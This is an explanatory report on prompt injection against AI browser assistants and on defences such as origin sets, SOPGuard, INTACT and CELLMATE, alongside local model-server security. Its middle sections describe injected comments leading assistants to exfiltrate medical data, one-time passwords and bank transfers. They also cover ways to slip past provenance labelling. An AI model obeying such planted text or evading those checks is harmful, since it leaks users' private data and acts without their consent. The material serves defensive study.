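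According to MDN's *Local network access*, the browser divides addresses into public, local (such as a home printer's) and loopback (for programs on the user's own computer). A public website needs the user's permission to contact a local or loopback address. The two permissions are now separate, so a site allowed to contact the printer isn't automatically allowed to contact programs on the computer. An embedded frame from another origin also needs the outer page's approval.

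The permission works against ordinary DNS rebinding because the browser checks the address the name resolves to, not just the name. Only pages with a secure connection can ask for the permission. An attacker's page usually has to use plain HTTP, because the local server has no certificate for the attacker's domain, so the page's request fails without a prompt. Van Ieperen concludes that the permission is an effective defence against the traditional form of the attack.

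#### Coverage in each browser

The first version of the permission in Chrome did not cover WebSockets, which the attack on OpenClaw used. Hubert Chao of the Chrome team announced in February 2026 that it would cover them from Chrome 147. Websites use a WebSocket to contact QZ's printing program, so QZ warned its customers to expect the prompt from 7 April. Microsoft introduced the permission in Edge 143, where it also did not cover WebSockets at first.

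Firefox has applied the restrictions to all users by default since July 2026, according to Mozilla's *153.0 Firefox Release* (2026), although Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) said Android would follow later. Mozilla then extended the restrictions to WebSockets in version 154, according to its engineer smayya in the company's bug tracker. Safari was further behind. In July 2026, Gower was still adding the basic check to WebKit, Safari's engine, which had no prompt to show the user (*Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub*, 2026).

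#### What the permission misses

Even in Chrome, some ways of reaching a local server remain open:

- **Opening a whole page.** The permission covers requests from a page and its frames, but not a tab or window that opens a local address. In early 2026 a researcher reported a form of DNS rebinding that uses this gap. It opens a new window, so the user has some chance of noticing.
- **Pages from the local network.** The draft standard requires permission for a request from a local address to a loopback one, but Chao wrote in February that Chrome didn't enforce this. A page served by a hacked router could then contact the model server without a prompt.
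- **Web pages inside Android apps.** Many apps display web pages with a component called WebView, which doesn't support the permission.
- **Bugs in the check.** Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5881 chromium-browser* (2026) describes one that let a specially made page get around the navigation restrictions. Google fixed it in Chrome 147.

van Ieperen also found a way to send a short message to a local program without permission, by hiding it in the name that a failed encrypted connection asks for. This worked in Chrome 144 and, even after the user had refused, in a test version of Firefox. It is useful for tracking people if the attacker controls a program on the device. It wouldn't let the recipe site use a model server, because the server receives only a failed connection.

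The protection this permission offers also depends on whether the user understands the prompt. According to QZ, Chrome says that a site wants to "Access other apps and services on this device", without naming the program. A user who agrees so that a shop can print a label has also allowed the shop's site to try to reach the model server.

Unnecessary prompts make careless approval more likely, because people who often see a prompt they don't understand may get used to clicking "Allow". Van Ieperen visited 45,000 popular websites and counted 73 attempts to contact local addresses. Many came from scripts that detect bots or from code that developers had forgotten to remove.

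### What the server has to do itself

A model server can't verify which browser a request comes from or what the user understood when approving it. It therefore needs its own checks, which should run before any prompt or other command.

**Checking the `Host` header** stops DNS rebinding. Doussot recommends that a server at a loopback address accept only `localhost` and the loopback addresses in this header, with the correct port. The server then rejects requests addressed to the recipe site's name, whatever address that name resolves to. Some networks filter out DNS answers that point to local addresses, but Doussot advises against relying on this as the main defence. Encrypting local connections also helps, because the server's certificate won't match the attacker's domain.

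**Checking the `Origin` header** stops unknown websites from sending commands or opening WebSockets. The server has to match the whole origin exactly against a list of allowed origins. Van Ieperen describes an ASUS driver program that checked only whether the name contained `driverhub.asus.com`. An attacker who registered `attacker.example` could pass that check by using `driverhub.asus.com.attacker.example`.

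If the user wants one website to use the local model, the server should add that site's origin to its list of approved origins rather than switch to a wildcard. A wildcard saves the user from registering each new application, but it gives every site the same access. Some servers approve every request's origin by copying it into their reply. This has the same effect as a wildcard and can be worse, because it can also let scripts read replies to requests that carry the user's cookies.

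**Authenticating clients** is necessary because only browsers guarantee that the `Origin` header is accurate. Other programs can forge or omit it. The server should create a long random token for each program or website allowed to use it, and limit wrong guesses, even those from the same computer. Tokens protect against websites better than against malware, because a malicious program that can read the user's files may still find another program's token.

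The token should also determine what its holder may do. A page that summarises text needs to run prompts, but not to install models, read logs or use the assistant's tools. In OpenClaw, one correct password gave access to every function of the operator's role.

**The server must also keep each client's context separate**, because two clients that have both proved their identity can still affect each other. Suppose the patient lets the clinic's website use the same server as a chat program on the laptop. In the format that many servers copy from OpenAI, the client sends the whole conversation with every request, so the server doesn't need to store anything between requests. The clinic's text then enters the chat program's context only through a server error. If the server saves conversations or reuses its KV cache, it has to label both by client and never search one client's data while answering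 another.

Even a careful label for a website is less precise than the browser's storage key, because the `Origin` header contains the origin of the frame that sent the request but not the site in the address bar. A map company with frames on both the clinic's and the recipe site's pages could use a saved conversation to recognise the patient. The server can avoid this by saving nothing between requests from websites and letting each page store its own conversation in the browser.

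## Assistants that read and act on many sites

A model server can keep its clients apart because each conversation belongs to one client, but a conversation with a browser assistant often involves several websites. If the patient asks which recipe suits the diet in the clinic's letter, the assistant can't keep the letter and the recipe page in separate sessions, because it needs both in the same context to answer.

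In the formula f(W, c, z), the context c now contains the patient's request, the letter and the recipe page, and a good answer depends on all three. The assistant's design therefore violates noninterference between the two sites. Starting a new session for each conversation still protects other conversations, but it doesn't protect the letter from the recipe page in the same context.

The harm depends on where the model's output can go. If the assistant only shows text to the patient, a hostile page can distort the answer, but the attacker has no obvious way to read the letter. An agentic browser can also open addresses, fill in forms and send messages while signed in as the patient, so it can send the letter's text to somebody else.

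### From a comment to an action

Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, divide an attack on such an assistant into four stages. With the two tabs, it could go like this:

1. **Injection.** Somebody posts a comment under a recipe. It says that, for a more accurate summary, assistants should check the reader's diet on the clinic's website and then open a certain link with the diagnosis added at the end.
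2. **Perception.** The patient asks for a summary of the recipe. The assistant's software copies the page into the context, including the comment.
3. **Interpretation.** The model works out the next step from everything in the context. It takes the comment for part of the task and plans to visit the clinic's site.
4. **Execution.** The software opens the clinic's site with the patient's cookies, reads the letter and opens the link. The diagnosis arrives at the commenter's server as part of the address.

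The comment contains no command to ignore the model's instructions. Shapira and colleagues found that injections work well when they look like help with the user's task, especially if the task is open-ended, such as a summary. In their tests on four assistants, such injections succeeded 80 to 100% of the time, depending on the goal.

Where the assistant runs determines what an attacker can gain. A browser extension works in the user's everyday browser and inherits all its logins. Some assistants start a fresh browser on the same computer, without the user's cookies but possibly with access to files. Others run on a remote machine and have neither, unless the user signs in there.

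### Why the assistant is a confused deputy

As in the BrowserOS example with Gmail, every check passes at the execution stage. The clinic's server receives a valid cookie from the patient's own browser, and the browser receives a request from the assistant, which is allowed to visit any site. The assistant is a confused deputy because it uses the patient's authority to act for the commenter.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published in January 2026, compares this to cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes the browser send a request to another site with the user's cookies attached. The assistant is more useful to an attacker in two ways. The same-origin policy normally stops the hostile page from reading the reply, but the assistant reads it and can pass it on. Websites also defend against forged requests by including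 in their forms a secret value that other sites can't read, but an assistant loads the form and submits it with the correct value.

Google similarly says that an attacker who takes control of an assistant that can use any site has in effect bypassed site isolation.

### Four trust zones

Trail of Bits sorts the places that data can be into four zones. The chat context is the conversation and the assistant's software on the user's device. Third-party servers run the model, if it isn't local. Browsing origins are the websites where the user has private data, each a zone of its own. The external network is everything else, including the attacker's pages. Four kinds of flow between the zones cause trouble:

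| Flow | From | To | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | External network | Chat context | The assistant reads the hostile comment |
| Context in | Browsing origins | Chat context | The assistant reads the clinic's letter |
| Reverse context in | Chat context | Browsing origins | The assistant cancels the patient's appointment |
| Context out | Chat context | External network | The assistant opens a link that contains the diagnosis |

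If the model runs on a company's server, "context in" also sends the letter to that company, with or without an attacker.

The attacks get worse as the flows combine. With injection alone, Trail of Bits got an assistant to state that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. When they added context out, they could leak the conversation, and when they also added context in, they could leak data from other sites where the user was signed in. By combining injection with reverse context in, they silently signed the user in to an account that the attacker controlled, where the user might then enter private information.

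A list of approved sites makes a poor defense against an assistant leaking data from its context ("context out"). Trail of Bits had an assistant add a user's name as a subdomain of `wikipedia.org` and open that address. The page doesn't exist, but the computer still has to look up the address, and anyone watching its unencrypted lookups can read the name.

The zones work less well when the attacker's text and the user's data are on the same site. Trail of Bits sent an Instagram user a malicious direct message, and when the user asked for a summary, the assistant leaked names and snippets from other conversations. A rule based on origins wouldn't have separated the message from the rest of the inbox, though it could have blocked a leak to another site.

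Trail of Bits does not name any products because the vendors declined to coordinate the disclosure, and it gives few figures for how often the attacks worked. Two academic studies from 2026 tested named products.

### Which assistants read across origins

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven agentic browsers in late January and early February. They built pages on two domains, each naming animals that a fictional Alice likes. For example, when the outer page mentioned cats and the frame inside it mentioned horses, an answer that included horses meant the assistant had read the frame.

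| Assistant | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Types into pages for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Only through chat memory | After switching to Agent Mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse mode |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
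| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

All seven assistants read pages as the signed-in user sees them. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome also read passwords that the page displayed as dots.

A "yes" means that the assistant did it at least once, and a "no" means that it failed in at least three more attempts, each in a new conversation. A "no" may reflect a limit in the software or a refusal by the model. A better-worded prompt can overcome a refusal, but it can't supply text that the software withholds. Firefox clearly withholds the frame's text. The user can read the prompt that the browser writes, which contains the outer page's text and doesn't mention the frame.

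Copilot read every tab without asking, which Trail of Bits calls "context in," but it couldn't type into any of them, which would have been the most obvious form of "context out."

#### The attack on Atlas

Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated data theft between origins only on Atlas in Agent Mode. The attacker's page contained a frame from another origin, a text box and an instruction. When the user asked for a summary, Atlas included the frame's contents and typed the summary into the box. The page then submitted it to the attacker's server. A hostile frame could also steal data from the page around it.

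The version with a hostile frame inside a private page is more dangerous. Most sites with private data don't let other sites frame their pages, or the browser withholds the cookies needed to show the user's data in the frame. But many sites that show private data also show advertisements, which are often frames from another origin.

OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a full prompt injection. The objection has some merit, because Roesner and Kohlbrenner call their injection simplified, and in their basic test of whether the assistant would follow a page's instructions, the user asked it to take any actions the page specified. The attack shows that nothing in Atlas's software stopped the data from crossing once the model complied, but not how easily an ordinary hostile page could get the model to comply.

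#### Preconditions in three other assistants

Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for the same attack because they read frames from other origins and could type into pages. The attack also needed a working injection, but all three refused to follow the test page's instructions, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner didn't try to develop a more sophisticated injection.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed what Claude for Chrome could do if an injection worked. It can run its own JavaScript in any page or frame. In their test, it followed instructions in a frame and changed the text of the outer page, which belonged to another origin. The user had to confirm this first, so the test was not a successful attack. The researchers still single out Claude for Chrome in their advice to users because of the access it has.

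In *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, Mascellino (2026) reported in June that the security company LayerX had bypassed the safeguards of several AI browsers, including Comet and Atlas.

#### How the vendors responded

Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that Roesner and Kohlbrenner call thoughtful. Anthropic, Mozilla and Perplexity hadn't replied when the study came out. The University of Washington, where both researchers work, later said that Perplexity had declined the report.

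According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*, Atlas stopped working on 9 August 2026, and OpenAI has since moved its main abilities to a Chrome extension with about 7 million users. Like Atlas, the extension can read open tabs and act on sites where the user is signed in, but it is different software, so the results for Atlas may not apply to it.

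### SOPBench: how often private data crosses

Roesner and Kohlbrenner established what assistants can reach. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often an attacker's text gets an assistant to move private data from one site to another. Their June benchmark, SOPBench, pairs ten kinds of pages containing private data, such as email, banking and pharmacy accounts, with five kinds of destination (X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms), for a total of 50 pairings. Most of the pages are imitations that GPT-5.4 generated.

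In each run, the user first gives the assistant an ordinary task on the source page, which leaves private data in the conversation. The user then gives it another ordinary task on the destination page, where the attacker has planted an instruction to write that data into the page. The attacker owns the whole page if it is a Google Form, but may control only a post or a comment on Reddit or GitHub.

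A run counts as a violation only if the assistant writes exactly the data that the attacker's instruction specified. If it reveals half an address or paraphrases a diagnosis, the run counts as safe, so the rates probably understate how often the assistant leaks private data.

Wang and colleagues tested five browsers with six language models between them. Two of the browsers, VisualWebArena and SeeAct, are older research systems. The results for the three current ones were:

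| Browser and attack | Runs per pairing | Lowest pairing | Highest pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserOS, hand-written injections | 100 | 3% | 100% |
| BrowserOS, injections refined by a language model | 100 | 31% | 100% |
| Comet, hand-written injections | 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Atlas, hand-written injections | 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Comet and Atlas are closed products that a person had to operate by hand, which is why they had only three runs per pairing. A single pairing's result for them means little. The totals are more informative. Atlas leaked in 99 of its 150 runs, or 66%. If every pairing really had a 66% chance of leaking, luck alone would produce three safe runs in

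0.34³ ≈ 4%

of the pairings, or about two of the 50. Atlas had exactly two. There is therefore no reason to think that those two pairings were safe.

Comet leaked in 92 of 150 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A few months earlier, it had refused the simple instructions in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's test. The two tests differ in other ways too, but the results suggest that refusing one crude injection is weak evidence that an assistant will resist a better one.

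The leak rate depended heavily on the destination. BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked in every run on Google Forms for nine of the ten kinds of source page, but in only 3 to 42% of runs on Reddit. An attacker who owns the whole page has more room to make the instruction convincing. Forms are also meant to collect information, so a request for an address looks normal there.

BrowserOS still leaked in 40 to 100% of runs on saved copies of real pages, depending on the model and pairing, so the imitation pages don't seem to explain the high rates.

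Starting a new conversation after visiting a private page would probably prevent the attack that SOPBench tests, because the private data would no longer be in the context. It wouldn't stop the assistant from following an injected instruction to open the private page again. Some assistants also carry information from old conversations into new ones, which memory poisoning exploits.

### Leaks without an attacker

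Wang and colleagues also tested BrowserOS without hostile text, and the results differed completely between two arrangements of the same kinds of page.

The destination page contained a frame showing a private page, such as an insurance account. The user asked the assistant to summarise the destination page and write the summary into a text box on it. The assistant wrote the private data into the box in every run, with all three models and every pairing tested.

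The user visited the private page and then the destination page in the same conversation, and the destination page contained no injection. Wang and colleagues saw no violations.

In both cases the private data was in the context when the assistant typed into the destination page, but the requests covered different things. "Summarise this page" includes the frame, because a person looking at the screen sees one page. The model did what the user asked, and nothing prompted either of them to notice that part of the page belonged to another origin. When the user visited the pages in sequence, the second request didn't refer to the insurance account, so nothing prompted the model to mention it, as an injected instruction would.

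Whether the first case breaks the same-origin policy is debatable, since the user asked for a summary of everything visible. Wang and colleagues count it because the user never asked to move data between origins. That seems right, because once the summary is in the box, the outer page's scripts can read text that the browser would otherwise keep from them. The 100% rate shouldn't alarm users too much, though, because most sites with private accounts don't let other sites frame them.

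The second result is weaker than noninterference because a strict test for copied data can't detect subtler effects. If an insurance claim in the context had made the assistant's Reddit comment more sympathetic to patients, Wang and colleagues would not have counted that as a violation.

### A bank transfer through Chrome's Prompt API

The assistants in these studies mostly use large models in the cloud. Mint Security's *Beware of the tiny agents in your browser* (2026) reports similar attacks with Gemini Nano, the small model behind Chrome's Prompt API.

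In one test, the user had a bank's page open in one tab and a news article in another. A comment under the article was disguised as an automated security notice from the bank. The assistant sent the bank tab's contents to the attacker's server, filled in the transfer form and clicked "Send transfer" while the user was still looking at the article. In the other test, a comment caused the assistant to send the attacker the address, title and visible text of every open tab it could read.

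#### What the tool could access

None of this access came from the Prompt API, whose specification lets a page send text, images or sound to a model and get text back. The API has no function for reading a tab, clicking a button or contacting a server.

Mint Security had written two browser extensions that supplied these abilities. Both had permission to read and change pages on all websites. Whenever the user opened a page, the extension started automatically, copied the page's text into a prompt, and gave the model tools to fill in a field in any tab, to click, and to send a web request to any address. One version could also list and read tabs step by step. The model only produced text naming a tool and its settings, and the extension's code then carried out the action without asking the user to confirm.

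Mint Security is clear that it found no flaw in Chrome or Gemini Nano and attacked no extension except its own.

#### Testing Denicola's view

The case contradicts Denicola's first argument to W3C's architecture group, that prompt injection isn't a concern when the developer prompts the model. Mint Security's code called the model with text that the commenter had partly written.

Denicola's revised argument, that the API gives web content no way into a developer's session, is literally true but didn't help here, because the extensions' own code put the comment into the session. Google's advice to developers of tools for browser assistants warns that models treat instructions and user data as a single sequence of tokens, which leaves them open to injected instructions (Chrome for Developers, 2026).

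A web page that uses the Prompt API does not give an injected instruction access to other sites. Denicola's position holds for this narrower claim, the one that matters most for isolating websites. The extensions reached other sites because their developer had given them access to every site.

Running the model on the device didn't help. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* makes the same point about two other products, one with a cloud model and one with a local model. Local processing keeps the bank page from the model's maker, but the extension can still send it to an attacker. The model's resistance to injection was also unreliable. One form of injection failed in all five of Mint Security's attempts, while others worded in plain language succeeded in all five.

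Mint Security argues that products such as Comet, Atlas and Claude for Chrome have the same basic structure as its extensions, and they do combine untrusted pages with tools that use the user's logins. But the extensions were easier targets than most of these products, because they acted on every page without a request and never asked for approval. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, Claude for Chrome needed permission to read other tabs and confirmation before it followed a page's instructions. The case is therefore weak evidence of how often a finished product would fail. An attack that Brave demonstrated in August 2025, and that Mint Security recounts, is better evidence. A hidden comment on Reddit made Comet take a user's email address and a one-time password from Gmail and send both to the attacker.

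## Enforcing origin boundaries around an assistant

A browser can limit which sites an assistant uses, to try to stop it from opening Gmail the way Comet did in that attack. It can also check what the assistant writes and where, to try to stop it from passing on what it finds, or keep the user's accounts out of its reach altogether. The defences below are meant to limit the damage even after the model has started following a hostile instruction.

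### Limiting which sites an assistant can use

On 28 January 2026, Chrome's assistant gained the ability to open sites and click for the user, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). Seven weeks earlier, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) described how Google planned to confine it. For each task, Chrome keeps two sets of origins. The assistant can read but not act on pages from the first set, and can read, click and type on pages from the second. If a frame's origin is in neither set, Chrome doesn't send the frame's content to the model.

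A gating function decides whether an origin is relevant to the task before Chrome adds it to a set. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, approves or rejects each action that the main model proposes. Neither receives the text of web pages. The critic gets only metadata about the action, so a hostile comment on a page can't reach it directly. If the critic keeps rejecting the main model's plans, the assistant can hand control back to the user.

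Suppose the patient asks for a summary of a recipe, and a comment tells the assistant to fetch the diagnosis from the clinic's site and open a link that contains it. In the full design, the attack has to pass three checks:

1. The main model proposes opening the clinic's site. The gating function compares this with the request for a recipe summary and should refuse.
2. If it agrees by mistake, Chrome finds the clinic on a list of sensitive sites, which covers banking and personal medical information, and asks the patient.
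3. If the patient agrees, the main model proposes the link. Chrome accepts addresses written by the model only if they are known and public, so an address ending in this patient's diagnosis should fail.

The last two checks follow fixed rules, while the first depends on a model's judgement. Chrome also scans each page for injected instructions and tries to get the user's permission before the assistant pays for something or sends a message.

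The read-only set matters when a task involves both sites. If the patient asks which recipe suits the diet in the clinic's letter, the assistant has to read both pages but doesn't have to type on either. With two sets, both sites could be read-only, and a hostile recipe page couldn't get the assistant to type the diagnosis into its comment box. But Parker says the first version tracked only the read-writable set. With only that set, Chrome seems to have no way to let the assistant read the recipe site without also letting it type there.

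#### The present state

It's unclear whether Google has added the read-only set since. Berschadski wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* (August 2026) that Chrome limits the assistant to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task", but didn't mention two sets or give test results.

One version of Chromium's source code (Chromium, 2025) has a single list of origins that the assistant may move to. By default, the browser asks the user before the assistant opens a sensitive site. The assistant can open a site that is new to the task but not sensitive without confirmation, unless a separate blocklist forbids it. The code comments describe a switch, off by default, that requires either Google's server or the user to confirm these moves.

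This doesn't show what an ordinary user's Chrome does. Google can override such settings in trials, and its servers may check an action before the browser receives it. The code may also be out of date, because a later Chromium listing of the same folder no longer contains the settings file.

Nobody seems to have published an outside test of the origin sets, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner found around the time of the launch that Chrome's assistant read frames from other origins. This would happen if Chrome wasn't yet enforcing a read-only set, but it could also happen if the gating function had classified the frames as relevant.

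The closest outside finding concerns the panel where the assistant runs. The Hacker News' *New Chrome Vulnerability Let Malicious Extensions Escalate Privileges via Gemini Panel* (2026) reports that Gal Weizman of Palo Alto Networks found a way for a browser extension with basic permissions to run its own code in that panel. The extension could then have taken screenshots of any website, read local files and used the camera. Google fixed the bug in early January. The attack didn't require manipulating the model, so limits on what the model may do would have been little help.

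### Labelling data with the site it came from

SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues added to BrowserOS, tracks where text came from and checks the text when the assistant writes it into a page. It doesn't limit where the assistant can go. To track origins, it keeps a database alongside the conversation. Each entry has a number, a piece of text, a set of origin labels and a list of the earlier entries the text was derived from.

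Suppose the user asks the assistant to order coffee with a discount code that the shop has sent by email:

1. **Labelling.** The assistant reads the message at `https://mail.example`. SOPGuard saves the message as entry 1 and labels it with the mail site's origin.
2. **Propagation.** The model picks out the code, BEANS20. SOPGuard asks the model which entries it used, and the model names entry 1. SOPGuard saves the code as entry 2 and gives it the same label.
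3. **More labelling.** The assistant opens the order form at `https://shop.example`. The form's text becomes entry 3, with the shop's label.
4. **The check.** The assistant tries to type BEANS20 into the form. SOPGuard finds the code in entry 2, sees that the label differs from the shop's origin, and pauses.
5. **Confirmation.** A pop-up warns the user that the assistant is about to write data from the mail site into the shop's page. If the user clicks "Approve", the assistant types the code.

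If a text depends on several entries, it gets all their labels. With *J* as the set of entries it depends on and O_j as the labels of entry *j*, the text's labels are

O = ⋃ O_j, for all *j* in *J*,

and a write needs approval if O contains any origin except the destination's. A sentence that combines the email with the shop's own page therefore still needs approval.

SOPGuard reduced violations on SOPBench to zero, both with injected instructions and with private pages in frames. Tasks took 2.07 to 5.79% longer. The share of tasks that BrowserOS completed changed by at most 1.2 percentage points on any of four benchmarks.

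Wang and colleagues also tested five programs that look for injected instructions in pages, and none did well at both catching hostile pages and not flagging harmless ones. WebSentinel was the best at catching hostile pages, missing at most 1%, but it also flagged 6 to 44% of harmless pages, depending on the website. SOPGuard doesn't have to recognise an injection, because it asks about any text that crosses between origins.

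#### When the model gets the labels wrong

Step 2 is the weak point because the model itself reports which entries it used. If a hostile shop gets the model to report that a code came only from the shop's page, the labels match and SOPGuard doesn't prompt the user. Wang and colleagues tested this attack on 100 cases. Hand-written instructions hardly increased the number of leaks. Instructions refined by another model increased it slightly, after many more attempts.

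The attack is difficult because one piece of text has to make the model both leak the code and misreport its origin. If the exact text is already in the database, SOPGuard doesn't query the model. An attacker might get around the database by having the code spelled backwards, for example, which would force SOPGuard to query the model.

The check that Wang and colleagues describe also applies to tools that fill in or type text. An assistant can leak a diagnosis by opening a link that contains it, so SOPGuard would need a similar check on addresses.

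The safest labelling rule would give every new text the labels of all the sites in the conversation, regardless of the model's output. This would never miss a transfer, but it would cause many needless warnings. Suppose an assistant visits several sites in one conversation and writes into pages 50 times in a day, and three of those texts come from another site. Labelling everything could produce 50 warnings. If the model assigned the labels instead, and flagged all three transfers and 5% of the 47 harmless writes, the user would get about five warnings.

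Wang and colleagues measured the labels' accuracy as the number of labels that both the model and human annotators chose, divided by the number that either chose. With GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3, the average score was at least 0.955 for conversations with two to ten origins. If a text came from one of ten sites, labelling it with all ten would score 0.1.

The smaller GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate, and Wang and colleagues warn that SOPGuard may not work as well with weak models. That would be a problem for an assistant that runs a small model on the user's device.

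### What the user's approval is worth

Wang and colleagues don't count a transfer as a violation if the user approved it, because they regard it as the user's own act, like copying and pasting. Zero violations therefore means that SOPGuard paused for the user's approval every time, but it doesn't measure how many users would have refused. If a user approves nine warnings in ten without reading them, an attack that SOPGuard always catches still succeeds 90% of the time.

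Reading the warning may not be enough either. If the coffee shop is hostile, hidden text on its order page could instruct the assistant to also enter the newest sign-in code from the user's bank, which is in the user's mail along with the discount code. As Wang and colleagues describe it, SOPGuard's pop-up shows the two origins, which are the same for both codes. A user who expects a warning about the mail site and the shop will probably approve it. The pop-up would protect users better if it also showed the text the assistant was about to type.

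One participant in a November 2025 discussion called confirmation fatigue the biggest problem with relying on people to supervise an assistant (W3C minutes, *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model*).

Approval also has to come from a person. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes an attack in which the user asks for a summary of an update about a billing system. A note injected into the page says the work is blocked until somebody clears an "access review", and recommends the default positive option on the next screen. That screen is a consent page on another origin, where clicking the button gives a service access that the user never mentioned. The click looks like the user's to the website. A browser should therefore show its own warnings outside the web page, where the assistant has no tool for clicking.

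### Limiting what each part of a page can cause

Chrome plans to hide frames with unrelated origins from the assistant, but the assistant would still see a lot of foreign content. Scripts that a website loads from other companies run with the site's origin, so the browser treats any text and buttons they write into the page as the site's own.

For *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), Iqbal loaded the front pages of 1,270 websites in September 2026 and recorded which script had created or changed each element, such as a link, a button or a paragraph. The browser's standard attribution wrongly assigned 58.7% of third-party elements to the website itself, including 90% of those that accept typed text. At least one of these misattributed elements appeared on 86% of the pages. Chrome's assistant would read them all as part of the site.

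An assistant shouldn't trust text from another company's script just because the site trusts that script to read and change the page. An honest script may pass on text from people who can't run code on the page. In one of Iqbal's examples, an insurer's script adds brokers' promotional notes to a comparison site, and one note tells AI assistants to open a quote from a different insurer than the one the user asked for. An assistant can also do things the script can't. A script on the recipe site can't open the clinic's letter, but it could write a sentence that persuades an assistant to open it.

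#### One element at a time

Iqbal's system, INTACT, uses the record of who made each element. It also notes what each element can do. A link can open an address, for instance, while a paragraph can't do anything. It then plans a task as follows:

1. It divides the page's code into pieces of about 1,500 characters and asks a language model which piece the task needs.
2. It shows the model the elements of that piece one by one, with the user's request and a list of the steps decided so far. The list contains no text from other elements.
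3. For each element, the model decides whether to click it, type into it, choose an option or leave it alone.
4. INTACT's own code attaches the decision to that element. It rejects a step that the element can't perform, and asks the user before any step on a third-party element.

Suppose a paragraph from an advertiser says "Click the transfer button to continue". When the model reads that paragraph, it can act only on the paragraph itself, and INTACT rejects clicks on paragraphs. When the model gets to the transfer button, its input no longer includes the advertiser's text.

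In the main test, Iqbal inserted one attack into each of 1,091 real pages and simulated an assistant that an attacker had fully persuaded by telling the model to obey injected instructions. A conventional planner, which reads the whole page at once, followed 73.1% of the attacks. INTACT's planner let 12.8% through, and none of these got further than a request for the user's consent.

In 546 of the attacks, the attacker added a field and asked the assistant to copy text into it from elsewhere on the page. INTACT's planner never copied the text, but in 132 of these attacks it proposed another step on the attacker's own elements, usually clicking a "Continue" button that looked like the next step of a form. In the other eight attacks that passed, it proposed clicking a note the attacker had written, a step INTACT rejects because a note can't be clicked.

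INTACT rarely interrupts ordinary work. When there was no attack, it would have asked for consent in 112 of the 1,091 tasks. In 58 of those, the third-party element was a cookie or similar consent dialog, and in another 22 it belonged to the website's own company under a different domain name. Because most of the requests concern nothing dangerous, they could still add to confirmation fatigue.

#### What the isolation costs

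Working without the rest of the page disrupted 3.7% of tasks, meaning that a judge found the conventional plan was suitable and INTACT's plan was not. This figure is uncertain because the judge was the same language model that made the plans, and Iqbal didn't carry out any of them. The judge also rated 10% of INTACT's plans clearly unsuitable, compared with 5% of the conventional ones.

Median planning time rose from 2.5 seconds to 83 seconds. Iqbal estimates that considering many elements at the same time would reduce this to about 12.5 seconds, but hasn't built that version. Model fees roughly doubled, to just under half a cent per task.

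INTACT assumes that the website is honest and counts whatever the site's server delivers as the site's content, which normally includes readers' comments. A comment on the recipe site still couldn't make the assistant click anything else. But if the comment contained a link labelled "Full recipe", the model might click it, and INTACT wouldn't ask the user. Iqbal also leaves out attacks that span several pages, such as those in SOPBench.

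### Checking requests as they leave the browser

A click is hard to judge because its effect depends on what is at that point on the screen. The same click could open an email or delete one. Forbidding the assistant to open a certain address doesn't work well either. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried this, and the assistant found the forbidden site through a search engine and clicked on the result.

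CELLMATE applies its rules to web requests, because deleting an email or placing an order nearly always requires one, whatever method the assistant uses. Each website publishes an "agent sitemap", which lists its requests and what they do. In an example that Meng and colleagues wrote for Amazon, a request to a certain checkout address is labelled "PlaceOrder". Policies then allow an action, forbid it or set a condition, such as a total of no more than $50. The assistant could still place two orders of $49 each, so a counter can limit it to one.

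In CELLMATE, a language model chooses the smallest set of policies that a task needs before the task starts. The model reads only the user's request and the policy descriptions, so web pages can't influence it. Once the user confirms the choice, it stays fixed, and CELLMATE blocks actions on sites that the task doesn't involve.

Three models that were current at the time chose exactly the right policies in at least 94% of the test tasks. Their mistakes included confusing a wish list with a shopping basket. CELLMATE slowed a series of page loads by 7.25% with a sitemap of 100 entries and by 15% with 300.

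To test the enforcement, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked assistant on GitLab, a site for software projects. The policies allowed only reading and writing issues, and CELLMATE blocked all 12 scripts when they tried other actions, such as deleting projects or creating access tokens.

All of those attacks needed an action the policies forbade. CELLMATE doesn't track where data comes from, and it can't prevent the misuse of an action it allows. If the user wants the assistant to post a comment, the assistant can post private data in that comment, which is how the GitHub attacks in SOPBench work. CELLMATE also doesn't inspect messages sent over WebSockets, and it gives little protection on a site whose sitemap is missing or incomplete.

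### Keeping accounts out of the assistant's reach

An assistant can't misuse an account that it isn't signed in to. Websites recognise a signed-in user by cookies, and each browser profile has its own cookies. Chrome allows several profiles, so the patient could reserve one for the assistant and sign in there to a shop but not to the clinic, the bank or email. If a comment then sent the assistant to the clinic's site, the assistant would reach only a login page.

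This protection depends on the user's habits. Each time the user signs in to another site in the assistant's profile, that profile becomes more like the ordinary one. A password manager that signs the assistant in automatically can also undo the separation. According to Parker, Chrome asks the user before its assistant signs in with a saved password.

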